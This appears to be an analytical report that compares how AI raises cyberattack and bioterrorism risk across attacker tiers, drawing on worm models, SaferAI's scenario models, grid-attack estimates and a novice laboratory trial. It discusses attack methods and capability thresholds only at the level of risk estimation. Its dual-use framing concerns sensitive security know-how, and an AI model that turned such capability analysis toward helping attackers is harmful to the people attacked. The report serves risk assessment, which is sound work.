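Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at about 12% without the uplift and 41% with it. The median superforecaster's estimate rose from about 5% to 15%. Expected damage from all data-damaging worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion for superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures implausible because they are about ten times what past attacks suggest.

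The experts' direct answers are hard to reconcile with their answers about each tier. They expect the chance of a $10 billion worm to rise by a factor of 3.5, but a baseline of 38% would exceed 100% if it even tripled. The two sets of answers could be consistent if AI also made the average worm more damaging. They also come from different rounds of a very small survey.

### Removing one tier at a time

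Removing a tier shows how much the result depends on it. This table uses the authors' estimates and $10 billion per attack.

| Tier removed | Baseline damage per year | Marginal risk, exploits | Marginal risk, whole worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $420 million | $530 million | $2.5 billion |
| TA1 | $420 million | $530 million | $2.5 billion |
| TA2 | $420 million | $380 million | $0.6 billion |
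| TA3 | $410 million | $430 million | $2.3 billion |
| TA4 | $290 million | $280 million | $2.3 billion |
| TA5 | $140 million | $530 million | $2.6 billion |

TA5 is the most important tier for baseline risk but the least important of the four upper tiers for marginal risk. Removing it slightly increases the marginal risk in the last column, because the model counts only the first attack of the year, and without TA5 that attack is more likely to come from another tier.

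TA2 has the opposite pattern. Removing TA2 makes no visible difference to the baseline but cuts the marginal risk by about three quarters if AI helps with the whole worm.

Replacing the authors' 4% estimate of TA3's willingness with the forecasters' 90% raises the baseline modestly, from $420 million to about $580 million. But it raises marginal risk from $530 million to $2.7 billion in the exploits version and from $2.5 billion to $8 billion in the whole-worm version, making TA3 the largest source of risk in both. Willingness has little effect at baseline because few TA3 groups could build a worm, but a large effect once AI makes them capable.

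All these results assume that a worm does the same damage whoever releases it. Some respondents thought weaker attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, because they would target their worms poorly. States may also hold back, as Russia did when it designed NotPetya to confine the damage to Ukraine. But less skilled attackers make more mistakes, and even North Korea's team left a kill switch in WannaCry that let a researcher drastically slow it within hours. If a TA2 worm caused only $1 billion of damage and other attackers' worms still caused $10 billion, the marginal risk in the whole-worm version would fall from $2.5 billion to less than $1 billion.

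### How many willing attackers are there?

Willingness describes the tier as a whole, so the model treats five willing attackers the same as 500. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the estimate depends on the size of the tier, and that a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

The omission matters little at baseline, when almost nobody in the large tiers could succeed. It matters much more with AI, because the model also treats capability as shared by the whole tier. If 25% of TA2 attackers can develop an exploit, then between 2,500 and 25,000 people can. The model instead treats the 25% as the chance that everyone in the tier can do it, with a 75% chance that nobody can.

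The table compares the two interpretations for TA2. The exploits columns use the paper's 8% chance of completing the other tasks, and the whole-worm columns use 100%. An average of 1.9 willing attackers corresponds to the paper's 85% willingness.

| Average number of willing TA2 attackers | Exploits: shared capability | Exploits: individual capability | Whole worm: shared capability | Whole worm: individual capability |
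|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 21% | 38% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 25% | 92% |
| 100 | 2% | 86% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

The number of willing attackers soon stops mattering if capability is shared, but it largely determines which attackers account for the risk if capability is individual. In the individual case, 100 willing attackers would make TA2 the dominant source of risk on the authors' figures, even if AI helped only with exploits.

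The individual interpretation fits the 25% better, because the 25% describes a study in which some people succeed and others fail. The 8% is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that 8% of lone professionals have the skill to finish a worm or that there is an 8% chance that a lone professional can do the job at all. In the second case, AI help with exploits could never raise TA2's chance of an attack above 8%, no matter how many willing attackers there were.

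Whether attackers' chances of success are independent or shared matters for hobbyists too. If one in a thousand hobbyists were willing to release a worm, an independent 0.1% chance of success for each would give a 63% chance of at least one successful attack, while a shared 0.1% chance would be too small to show after rounding.

Accounting for attackers' persistence would instead lower the estimate. The study in the scenario measures what people achieve in three months of full-time work, but many willing attackers would give up sooner, and the worm model has no input for this. If hackers gave up as quickly as Righetti assumes potential bioterrorists do, and all those who gave up early failed, the number of capable TA2 attackers would fall by about two thirds.

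### The record of past worms

Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of costly cyberattacks includes 17 major worm attacks between 1999 and 2017. Halstead and Righetti attribute three of them to attackers in the weakest tiers, TA1 and TA2, and tentatively attribute five more to the same tiers. All eight date from 2004 or earlier. TA3 groups released three of the others, North Korea and Russia released one each, and nobody knows who was behind the remaining four.

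The damage figures behind the dataset are poor. Estimates for one worm, SoBig, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at a single congressional hearing. Halstead and Righetti still think the decline after 2004 is real, because email filters and automatic updates made worms much harder to spread. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took an estimated two person-weeks to write. They estimate that WannaCry took three to 25 person-months, excluding work on the exploit.

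The early worms are evidence that low-skilled attackers will release worms when they can. They are weaker evidence that these attackers are willing to destroy data, since only two of the eight worms, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, were designed to do so. They also provide a rough check on the number of willing attackers. Eight attacks in six years is 1.3 a year, or two a year if the weakest tiers were also responsible for the four unattributed worms. That is close to the 1.9 in the top row of the table and far below 100. But the dataset leaves out worms that failed to spread, and there may be many more capable programmers today.

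A leak in 2017 is a more direct test of what happens when exploits become available. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other stolen NSA tools. WannaCry followed in four weeks and NotPetya in under eleven. No individual or criminal group is known to have released a comparable data-damaging worm, which suggests that the other tasks still stopped most of them. They also had little time, because Microsoft had already issued a patch and potential victims were installing it. Within about a month of the leak, an unidentified developer released EternalRocks, a worm of similar complexity with no destructive payload.

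Setting every tier's exploit capability to 100% simulates such a leak. The chance of at least one data-damaging worm in the next year becomes 15% on the authors' figures, 56% on the experts' and 60% on the forecasters'. A TA4 state and a TA5 state did both attack, though the authors' figures put the chance of that at only about 0.1%.

Halstead and Righetti offer an explanation that would make the event less surprising. Russia, and perhaps North Korea, may already have had elite exploits but saved them for espionage, because using one in a worm exposes it. A leaked exploit would soon be useless anyway, so they had less reason to save it.

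If so, willingness depends on how scarce exploits are, but the model keeps willingness fixed when AI makes exploits plentiful. Doubling TA4 and TA5 willingness in the exploits version would raise the model's estimate of marginal risk from $530 million to about $1.2 billion. States could then account for most of the added risk, even though AI improves the leading states' capability very little.

### Progress since the survey

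The survey ended before April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, an AI model with much stronger hacking abilities. Mythos produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

Halstead and Righetti thought Mythos did not meet the conditions of their scenario because no version without strong safeguards was publicly available. They could not rule out that a freely downloadable model with the same ability and no safeguards would meet them. The median expert had expected AI to reach this level in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. The authors now call these forecasts conservative.

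They also note that expert teams with very large computing budgets produced the Mythos results. The cost of running the AI could therefore determine which tier gains first. The attempts with Opus 4.6 cost about $4,000, which is within a TA2 attacker's $10,000 limit. If a reliable elite exploit cost $500,000 in computing, TA3 groups and states could afford it, but lone professionals could not until prices fell.

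The scenario may also miss ways for weak attackers to become capable, because Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that combine many weaker exploits and worms that use AI to change their own code as they spread. Scientific American has described a prototype AI-powered worm, confined to an isolated virtual environment, that can learn as it goes and does not rely on a single weakness. If worms like this can spread widely without an elite exploit, weaker tiers of attackers could become dangerous before AI passes the scenario's test.

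## Does AI add more risk through weak or strong attackers in other cyber models?

Worms are only one kind of cyberattack, and most cybercrime is less costly and more frequent. The nine models that SaferAI published in December 2025 range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Across these models, AI does not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional rise in expected harm, but a smaller proportional rise in a more harmful crime can add more harm in total.

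### The nine scenarios

Each model covers one tier of RAND's scale, one type of target and one method of attack.

| Scenario | Tier | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Deceptive emails, then altered invoices |
| Data breach | OC2 | Clinics, law firms, schools and similar | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| Access broker | OC2 | Small and medium firms | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals |
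| Denial of service | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Flooding servers with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
| Small-firm ransomware | OC3 | Firms with revenue of $10–50 million | Stealing and encrypting data |
| Large-firm ransomware | OC3 | Firms with revenue of $250 million–$1 billion | Stealing and encrypting data |
| Small infrastructure | OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage that cuts power to tens of thousands of customers |
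| Large infrastructure | OC4 | Electricity company serving several US states | Sabotage that cuts power to about 1 million customers |
| Espionage | OC5 | Large defence contractor | Stealing designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

SaferAI's researchers picked these from a much longer list of combinations. They favoured attacks that have been common, dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. That last rule limits what the results can show about tiers. If AI helped state hackers with only one or two kinds of attack, only those would be included, and states would appear to gain more from AI than they do.

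### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Each model uses the basic equation, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers estimated each factor first without AI and then for attackers who had an AI system with a certain score on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

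The researchers ordered each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate what each factor would be if the AI could solve every task up to a given one. The small-firm ransomware model has ten factors because it has a separate factor for each step of the attack. It uses five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 estimates.

The published results compare the baseline with two levels of AI performance. The first is the best available in late 2025, when AI could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second is saturation, where AI can solve even the hardest tasks used in the models. This level was hypothetical at the time of the research.

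An attacker has to complete every step, but when a step can be completed in more than one way, the same AI tool can help weak attackers more than strong ones. Suppose a skilled gang can break into 60% of networks through software flaws and 40% through phishing. If the two are independent and the gang tries both, it gets into 76% of networks. An amateur who is equally good at phishing but can exploit flaws in only 5% of networks gets into 43%. If AI raises the success rate of phishing to 70% for both, the gang's total rises by about a sixth, to 88%, and the amateur's rises by about two thirds, to about 72%. The gang gains less because it could already get into many of the same networks through software flaws.

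Two assumptions affect the comparison between tiers. The first is that every attacker can fully use the AI's dangerous capabilities. In practice, a state could adapt a freely downloadable AI model and run it on its own computers, while an amateur might not get past the safeguards on a commercial one, so the risk models may overstate uplift for the weakest attackers. The second is that defences stay the same. SaferAI expects operators of small infrastructure to adopt AI more slowly than attackers do, so this assumption may be more accurate for small targets than for large ones.

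### Changes in expected harm by tier

With AI at the late-2025 level, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, large-firm ransomware and espionage.

| Tier | Scenario | Expected harm, late-2025 AI | Chance of success, late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing | Largest proportional rise | Higher |
| OC2 | Data breach | Higher | No improvement |
| OC2 | Access broker | Higher | Higher |
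| OC3 | Denial of service | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 | Small-firm ransomware | Higher | Higher |
| OC3 | Large-firm ransomware | Lower | Higher |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure | Higher | Higher |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure | Higher | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower | No improvement |

Going from late-2025 AI to saturation raised expected harm further. It also raised the chance of success in every scenario except espionage, where the chance stayed about the same. The estimates for large infrastructure were based on the reasoning that late-2025 AI could not help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits, but that AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could.

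The researchers found no clear link between an attacker's tier and the proportional rise in either expected harm or the chance of success. The top and bottom rows of the table suggest that AI helps weak attackers more, but the rows between them don't support a trend.

The two falls are also only weak evidence that AI is useless to capable attackers. For every scenario except small-firm ransomware, the estimates of AI's effect came from a language model simulating cybersecurity experts. Its reasoning was that late-2025 tools might mislead a skilled team or slow it down. It lowered several factors only slightly, because an OC5 attacker could mostly avoid these problems. Small reductions compound, so if all four factors fall by 5%, expected harm falls by 19%.

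Part of the fall came from how wide the simulated experts' ranges were. For quantities such as damage, the models use a distribution whose average is:

Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $30 million, with an average of $6.5 million. With AI, a simulated expert might raise the most likely figure to $3 million but give a range of only $1.5 million to $6 million. The average then falls by half, to $3.25 million, even though the expert thinks a typical attack has become 50% more damaging, because the new range leaves out the very expensive cases. The researchers found that simulated experts did often give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline in these scenarios, which lowered the averages.

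### Which factors drive the increase?

SaferAI's measures of uplift help to separate the causes of a change in expected harm. "Volume uplift" is the proportional change in the total number of attacks, which is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes. "Efficacy uplift" is the proportional change in the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the two by the proportional change in damage per successful attack gives roughly the proportional change in expected harm.

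At both levels of AI, attack volume rose most for OC1 phishing and OC2 data breaches. Late-2025 AI did not improve the chance of success for data breaches, so the higher expected harm must come from more attacks, more damage per success, or both. In large-firm ransomware, by contrast, gangs became more likely to succeed, but expected harm still fell. The simulated experts' doubts about AI in that scenario were specifically about the size of ransom payments. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell.

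To compare the factors directly, the researchers used Shapley values to give each one a share of the change, as Iooss and Prieur do for uncertainty. On a log scale, a factor's Shapley value in a multiplicative model is the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one. If AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5 and the chance of success by 2, and changes nothing else, their shares are 37% and 63%.

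The main factor varied by scenario, and a factor that was crucial in one could be insignificant or even negative in another. The only consistent pattern was that the number of attempts per attacker never contributed most. The simulated experts thought that more frequent attacks would make attackers easier for the police to detect, and that many attackers lacked the infrastructure to support them. If they are right, AI that saves attackers time does not increase the number of attacks in proportion to the time saved.

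The steps that matter within an attack can also change as AI improves. In the small-firm ransomware model, most of the increase in the chance of success with late-2025 AI came from one step, gaining higher access rights on a computer the gang had already entered. Spreading to other computers on the network then became harder than gaining those rights. A gang already good at gaining access rights would therefore benefit less from late-2025 AI than one good at spreading through networks, even if both were in the same tier. At saturation, the gains were spread more evenly across the steps.

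### Can the same attackers reach better-defended targets?

AI might help an attacker succeed more often against the usual victims, and it might also let the attacker move on to larger ones, which SaferAI calls target uplift. The researchers included two pairs of scenarios to look for target uplift. Each pair has one tier of attacker and two sizes of target.

The two ransomware models both assume a gang with about ten members and $1 million, but one gang attacks small firms and the other attacks large ones. The small firms have basic security and pay an average ransom of about $100,000, while the large ones are better protected and pay about $1 million. With AI, the number of gangs attacking small firms rises, while the number attacking large firms barely increases. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if AI were letting gangs move from small firms to large ones. Successful attacks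 also increase a lot against small firms and only modestly against large ones.

The results for the infrastructure pair are mixed. The number of attackers targeting the large electricity company rises relative to the number targeting the small one, especially between late-2025 AI and saturation. But the number of successful attacks rises less for the large company. AI therefore seems to lead OC4 attackers to choose harder targets without making them equally successful there.

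The pairs are an indirect test because each model estimates its own group of attackers separately. If 20 gangs switched from attacking small firms to large ones, and 20 newcomers took their place, the small-firm model would show no change. The large-firm model would show 20 more gangs, but not that they used to attack small firms. The ransomware result may also partly reflect who made the estimates, since the human panel for small-firm ransomware expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did.

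SaferAI's researchers had more difficulty modelling attacks that a given type of attacker does not yet carry out, such as an amateur sabotaging the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of such attacks is zero, and any proportional increase leaves it at zero. A modeller would have to estimate the new number of attackers and attempts directly, with no past cases as a guide. The nine scenarios avoid this problem by matching each tier of attackers to attacks it already carries out. They therefore leave out the change that mattered most in the worm and bioterrorism models, in which AI enables many people to do something they previously could not.

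### A larger uplift can add less harm

SaferAI's main results are ratios of expected harm with AI to expected harm at baseline. A ratio shows how much a scenario has changed, but the added harm also depends on how large the baseline was:

Marginal risk = baseline harm × (ratio − 1)

The next table compares two invented tiers of attackers. In this example, AI increases the number of amateur fraudsters by half and doubles their chance of success. For ransomware gangs, it only raises the chance of success from 5% to 6%.

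| | Amateurs, baseline | Amateurs, with AI | Gangs, baseline | Gangs, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 15,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected annual harm | $100 million | $300 million | $2 billion | $2.4 billion |

AI triples the harm from amateurs and raises the harm from gangs by only 20%, but this adds $200 million a year in harm from amateurs and $400 million from gangs. AI would have to multiply the amateurs' harm by five to add as much harm through them as through the gangs. Amateurs still account for a third of the marginal risk, compared with 5% of the baseline harm.

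Each tier's Shapley shares divide up that tier's own change, whatever its size, so they don't show which tier matters more either. The success rate accounts for 63% of the change for amateurs and 100% for gangs, even though it rose much more for amateurs.

Absolute estimates also need a reliable baseline, and figures for cybercrime vary widely. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. A 10% increase would add $50 billion to the first figure and $1.7 billion to the second. The FBI figure covers only what people report to one country's police, so the global estimate is a better starting point, although it also includes spending on defence.

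Under-reporting could also distort the comparison between tiers. If victims of small frauds report them less often than large companies report ransomware, an analyst who relies on reported losses will set the amateurs' baseline too low. The analyst will then underestimate the harm AI adds through amateurs by the same proportion, even with a correct estimate of AI's effect on them.

### Target and method change along with the tier

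The ideal way to learn how attackers' resources affect uplift is to compare attackers from different tiers who use the same method against the same targets. The nine scenarios don't allow that comparison. Between OC1 and OC5, the attacker's money, skill and staff change, but the method also changes from phishing to espionage, and the target from a small firm to a defence contractor.

OC1 and OC5 have only one scenario each, so the models can't separate the effect of being an amateur from the effect of phishing, or the effect of being a state from the effect of espionage. The simulated experts expected a large uplift for phishing because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. Those reasons apply to any attacker, so a criminal syndicate that sent the same emails might gain just as much.

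The closest match across tiers is between OC1 phishing and the OC2 access broker, since both involve sending deceptive emails to small and medium firms. But the OC1 amateur alters an invoice and collects the money, while the broker sells passwords to someone else. Most of the harm from the broker occurs when the buyer uses those passwords. SaferAI's researchers estimated this harm by assuming that buyers carry out ransomware attacks. The damage attributed to the broker therefore depends on what better-resourced criminals do next, and an analyst could reasonably assign some of it to OC3.

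Adding up the scenarios in each tier would not show which tier causes the most harm. OC3 has three scenarios and OC1 has one, so OC3's total would partly reflect the choice of what to model. Each scenario is also narrow, because experts find specific attacks easier to estimate. SaferAI's researchers say that covering much more of the total risk would take many more models, and the omitted harm could be substantial. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that cybercrime does cumulative harm through many separate incidents, while AI companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single large ones. Amateurs could therefore be a major source of yearly losses without causing any incident large enough to appear in such a framework.

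### A later model assumes different effects for different tiers

Anterola and colleagues built on SaferAI's method in July 2026 to compare AI companies' safety thresholds. Their cyber model divides attacks among five attacker tiers, AT1 to AT5. It combines the number of attackers and their attempts into a single figure for attack volume, so it can't distinguish a thousand new criminals from existing criminals who attack more often.

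In Anterola and colleagues' central calculations, AI increases the volume of attacks and raises the chance of success for the three lowest attacker tiers (AT1 to AT3), while damage per successful attack stays fixed. If, for example, AI doubled the volume in every tier and made attacks by the lowest three 50% more likely to succeed, harm from those tiers would triple, while harm from the top two would only double. Weaker attackers gain proportionally more because the researchers assumed that AI would improve their success rates. The researchers describe all their input values as illustrative, so the result is not independent evidence for that assumption.

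Because the model fixes the damage per successful attack, it also largely excludes target uplift. A gang that used AI to move from attacking small firms to attacking large ones would do more damage with each success. The model could represent this only as extra attacks in the large-firm category, which a modeller would have to add by hand.

Other evidence suggests that weak and strong attackers both gain from AI, but in different ways. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that only highly capable attackers are likely to make full use of frontier AI in advanced operations in the near term, though a wider range of attackers would get some uplift by adapting commercial and open models. According to the paper's forecast, many criminals will never discover new software flaws themselves but will buy AI-enhanced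 services that produce phishing kits or adapt published exploits.

If so, an attacker's own skill becomes a worse predictor of what they can do. A person with OC1 skills and a few hundred dollars might rent a tool that someone with OC3 skills built. A modeller who splits risk by tier could record this as a higher success rate for OC1 or as greater reach for OC3. If they counted it only once, the choice would change each tier's share of the risk but not the total.

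### Attacks on the power grid

An attack on a national power grid would need far more resources than any SaferAI scenario below OC4. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. SaferAI's large infrastructure scenario cuts power to about 1 million customers.

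In the report, attackers could cause such a blackout either by physically damaging critical equipment or by starting a cascade of failures and then preventing recovery. Both methods are limited mainly by the organisational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than by a single technical bottleneck like the elite exploit in the worm model. Team size therefore matters more than it does for a worm, which spreads to new computers without more staff.

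A calculation shows why this favours strong attackers. Suppose an attacker has to disable at least 40 of 50 sites at about the same time, and the attempts are independent. An attacker with a 95% chance at each site is almost certain to succeed, while one with a 50% chance at each site has about a 1 in 84,000 chance. If AI raised the weaker attacker's chance at each site to 80%, their overall chance would rise to 58%, while the stronger attacker would gain almost nothing. But the weaker attacker would also need enough people, or AI agents, to work on 50 sites at once, so AI that only improved one person's skill would not be enough.

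GovAI concludes that an AI system able to give lower-skilled attackers this capacity would probably create more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states might already have this capacity. It is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect risk, because the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them strongly outside an active conflict.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 90% chance of being able to carry out an attack causing $100 billion in harm, and a 1% chance each year of choosing to if able. Expected annual harm is $900 million. If AI made success certain, it would rise to $1 billion. If a war instead raised the chance of the state choosing to attack to 10%, expected annual harm would reach $9 billion without any help from AI. For attackers this capable, an error in estimating willingness could easily matter more than any plausible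 error in estimating how much AI helps them.

Attackers' willingness to cause harm can also limit the size of an attack. In SaferAI's large infrastructure scenario, the attackers want to cause billions of dollars of losses without provoking unequivocal retaliation, so they might not cause ten times as much damage even if AI enabled them to.

Attacks causing $10 billion of damage appear qualitatively easier, and GovAI thinks they may be a more useful basis for deciding when an AI system needs extra safeguards. If damage is proportional to the number of people affected, such an attack would still cut power to about 10 million people for a week. But it would need fewer simultaneous intrusions, so attackers below the top tier would need less additional capacity to attempt it.

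## How well supported are the figures for each attacker tier?

Most of the tier figures in these models are based on judgement. The bioterrorism model draws on a survey of 68 people, and eight of the nine SaferAI cyber models rely on a language model simulating experts. A few experiments now provide a check on judgements like these. Specialists overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory, and AI passed difficult computer-based tests sooner than specialists had predicted.

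### The 2025 biorisk survey

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. About four in five of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Everyone estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then again for 13 hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

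Those totals don't distinguish between tiers, but some of the other questions did. Righetti extracted the figures below and compared them with other evidence before choosing his own.

| Input | Survey | Righetti's central value |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success, biology PhDs | About 11% | 20% |
| Laboratory success, STEM bachelors | About 1% | 1% |
| Willingness per million experts per year | 10 (0.03–33) | 0.3 |
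| Willingness per million non-experts per year | 0.1 (0.01–10) | 0.03 |

Both willingness ranges span a factor of about a thousand. Answers about laboratory success also covered several orders of magnitude, even after the most extreme answers were excluded. Respondents agreed more about the order of the tiers, since many answers implied that someone with a PhD was over ten times as likely to succeed as someone with a bachelor's degree.

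The survey's willingness figures are hard to reconcile with its overall forecast. A rate of ten per million would mean that one or two biology PhDs start an attempt every year. With the survey's 11% laboratory success rate and Righetti's values for the remaining inputs, PhDs alone would have a 2.1% chance of causing an epidemic each year. That is seven times the 0.3% that the median expert forecast for human-caused epidemics of every kind. Righetti counts epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths, but nearly all the death tolls he assumes exceed 100,000, so the difference in definitions explains little of the gap.

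Righetti calls the calculation behind these rates "hacky" and notes that two people's answers implied one attempt a year for every thousand people. He treats the results as an upper limit. His own rate is about 33 times lower than the survey's for PhDs, but only about three times lower for people with bachelor's degrees. Using his rates instead of the survey's reduces the total baseline risk and lowers the PhDs' share of it from over 90% to 76%.

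The forecasts of AI's effect have a different problem, which is that people may overestimate how much a striking test result will change their minds. Most respondents did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had forecast that the risk would be about 1.5% if AI reached that level. But when the institute later asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median answer was still 0.3%, though the two groups and the wording of the question differed.

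### How large is the gap between novices and experts?

In an earlier study, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2024, 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of making a virus and highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance. These ranges match the bands for "remote chance" and "likely" on the Probability Yardstick, which UK intelligence analysts use to turn such terms into numbers. The bands can be too wide for a risk model, even if they suit an intelligence briefing. For example, 0–5% of the 20 million people with STEM bachelor's degrees is anywhere from zero to one million people.

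In Righetti's model, a 5% success rate for attackers with bachelor's degrees would raise the baseline risk from that group to 0.16% a year, above the 0.12% from attackers with PhDs. If their success rate were zero, attackers with bachelor's degrees would add no risk. The 2024 estimate therefore supports the view that experts are much more capable than novices, but it can't show which tier accounts for more of the risk.

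Righetti also tried to estimate success rates from records of human error. A standard method in safety engineering gives skilled workers a 2% error rate on routine actions. If making a virus takes 100 such actions and any error ruins the attempt, an expert would succeed 13% of the time. The same method gives novices roughly four times that error rate, which cuts their success rate to 0.02%, more than 500 times lower than the expert's.

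If novices made only twice as many errors as experts, their success rate would be 1.7%. The one direct laboratory comparison Righetti cites, by Kim and colleagues (2024), found a twofold difference, but for a very simple skill. Inexperienced people made a mistake with a pipette about once in 4,000 uses, and experienced people once in 8,000. At those rates, 78% of inexperienced people and 88% of experienced people would make no mistakes in 1,000 uses. The estimated effect of expertise can therefore be very small or nearly decisive, depending on which errors the modeller counts. Righetti uses the calculation only as a rough check, and it assumes that nobody notices a mistake and tries again.

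### SaferAI's panel of nine

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine experts considered only the small-firm ransomware scenario and gave estimates before and after an online workshop led by superforecasters.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chances of success. Their disagreement about attackers and damage grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about the chances of success stayed about the same. The panel therefore gives the least guidance on how many people would join a tier, and how much harm they would do, if AI became much better at hacking.

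Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from everyone else's, which would suggest that they knew when to be unsure. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Each expert supplies a ninth of the simulation runs, so one misunderstanding can visibly change the result.

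### Can simulated experts rank the tiers?

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each one. They tested this method on the small-firm ransomware scenario, where they had human answers for comparison. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

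These differences multiply, so if the simulated figures for the number of attackers and the damage were each 70% below the human ones, expected harm would be 11 times lower. If the number of attempts were also 70% lower, it would be 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with human estimates as with simulated ones.

The size of the bias probably depends on how AI helps attackers, so it could change the order of the tiers. A bias that was the same for every tier would leave the order unchanged. Suppose simulated experts predict that AI will triple the harm from two tiers, in the first by making attacks more likely to succeed and in the second by tripling the number of attackers. If their probabilities match human judgement but their predicted number of attackers is 70% too low, human experts would estimate a threefold rise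 for the first tier and a tenfold rise for the second.

In the SaferAI results, the number of attacks rose most for OC1 phishing and OC2 data breaches. Human experts might therefore revise those scenarios upwards the most, which would strengthen the case that AI helps weak attackers more. They might also turn the small falls in harm from large-firm ransomware and espionage into rises. Both changes are uncertain because the only human panel studied an OC3 gang. One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated figures for implausible ones, but that is a much weaker test than asking people for independent estimates.

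Small-firm ransomware could also look much more affected by AI than the other eight scenarios just because people supplied its numbers.

The human experts' figures are not necessarily more accurate than the simulated experts' figures. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts resembled the more conservative members of the panel. In the biology trial described next, the more conservative human forecasters were the most accurate.

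### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience do some of the work of making a virus. They ran a randomised trial with 153 participants for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, participants were given all the materials but minimal instructions and attempted three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

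According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI. Those percentages represent about five people and four people, respectively. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points.

The result is evidence against an effect as large as the ten-point rise in Righetti's AI scenario, at least for 2025 models and these tasks. It doesn't rule out smaller effects that would still matter. Raising the success rate of people with bachelor's degrees from 1% to 2% would double that tier's risk, but a trial would need more than 2,000 people per group to detect that reliably. About 100 per group would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 11%.

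The trial is most directly relevant to one input, the laboratory success of novices. Its 6.6% success rate is higher than the 1% in the bioterrorism model, but the two numbers measure different things. The trial's core tasks are necessary but not sufficient for making a virus, and the trial left out people who would have given up in the first few weeks of a real attempt. The 1% could therefore be right, though the trial doesn't confirm it.

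Before the results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

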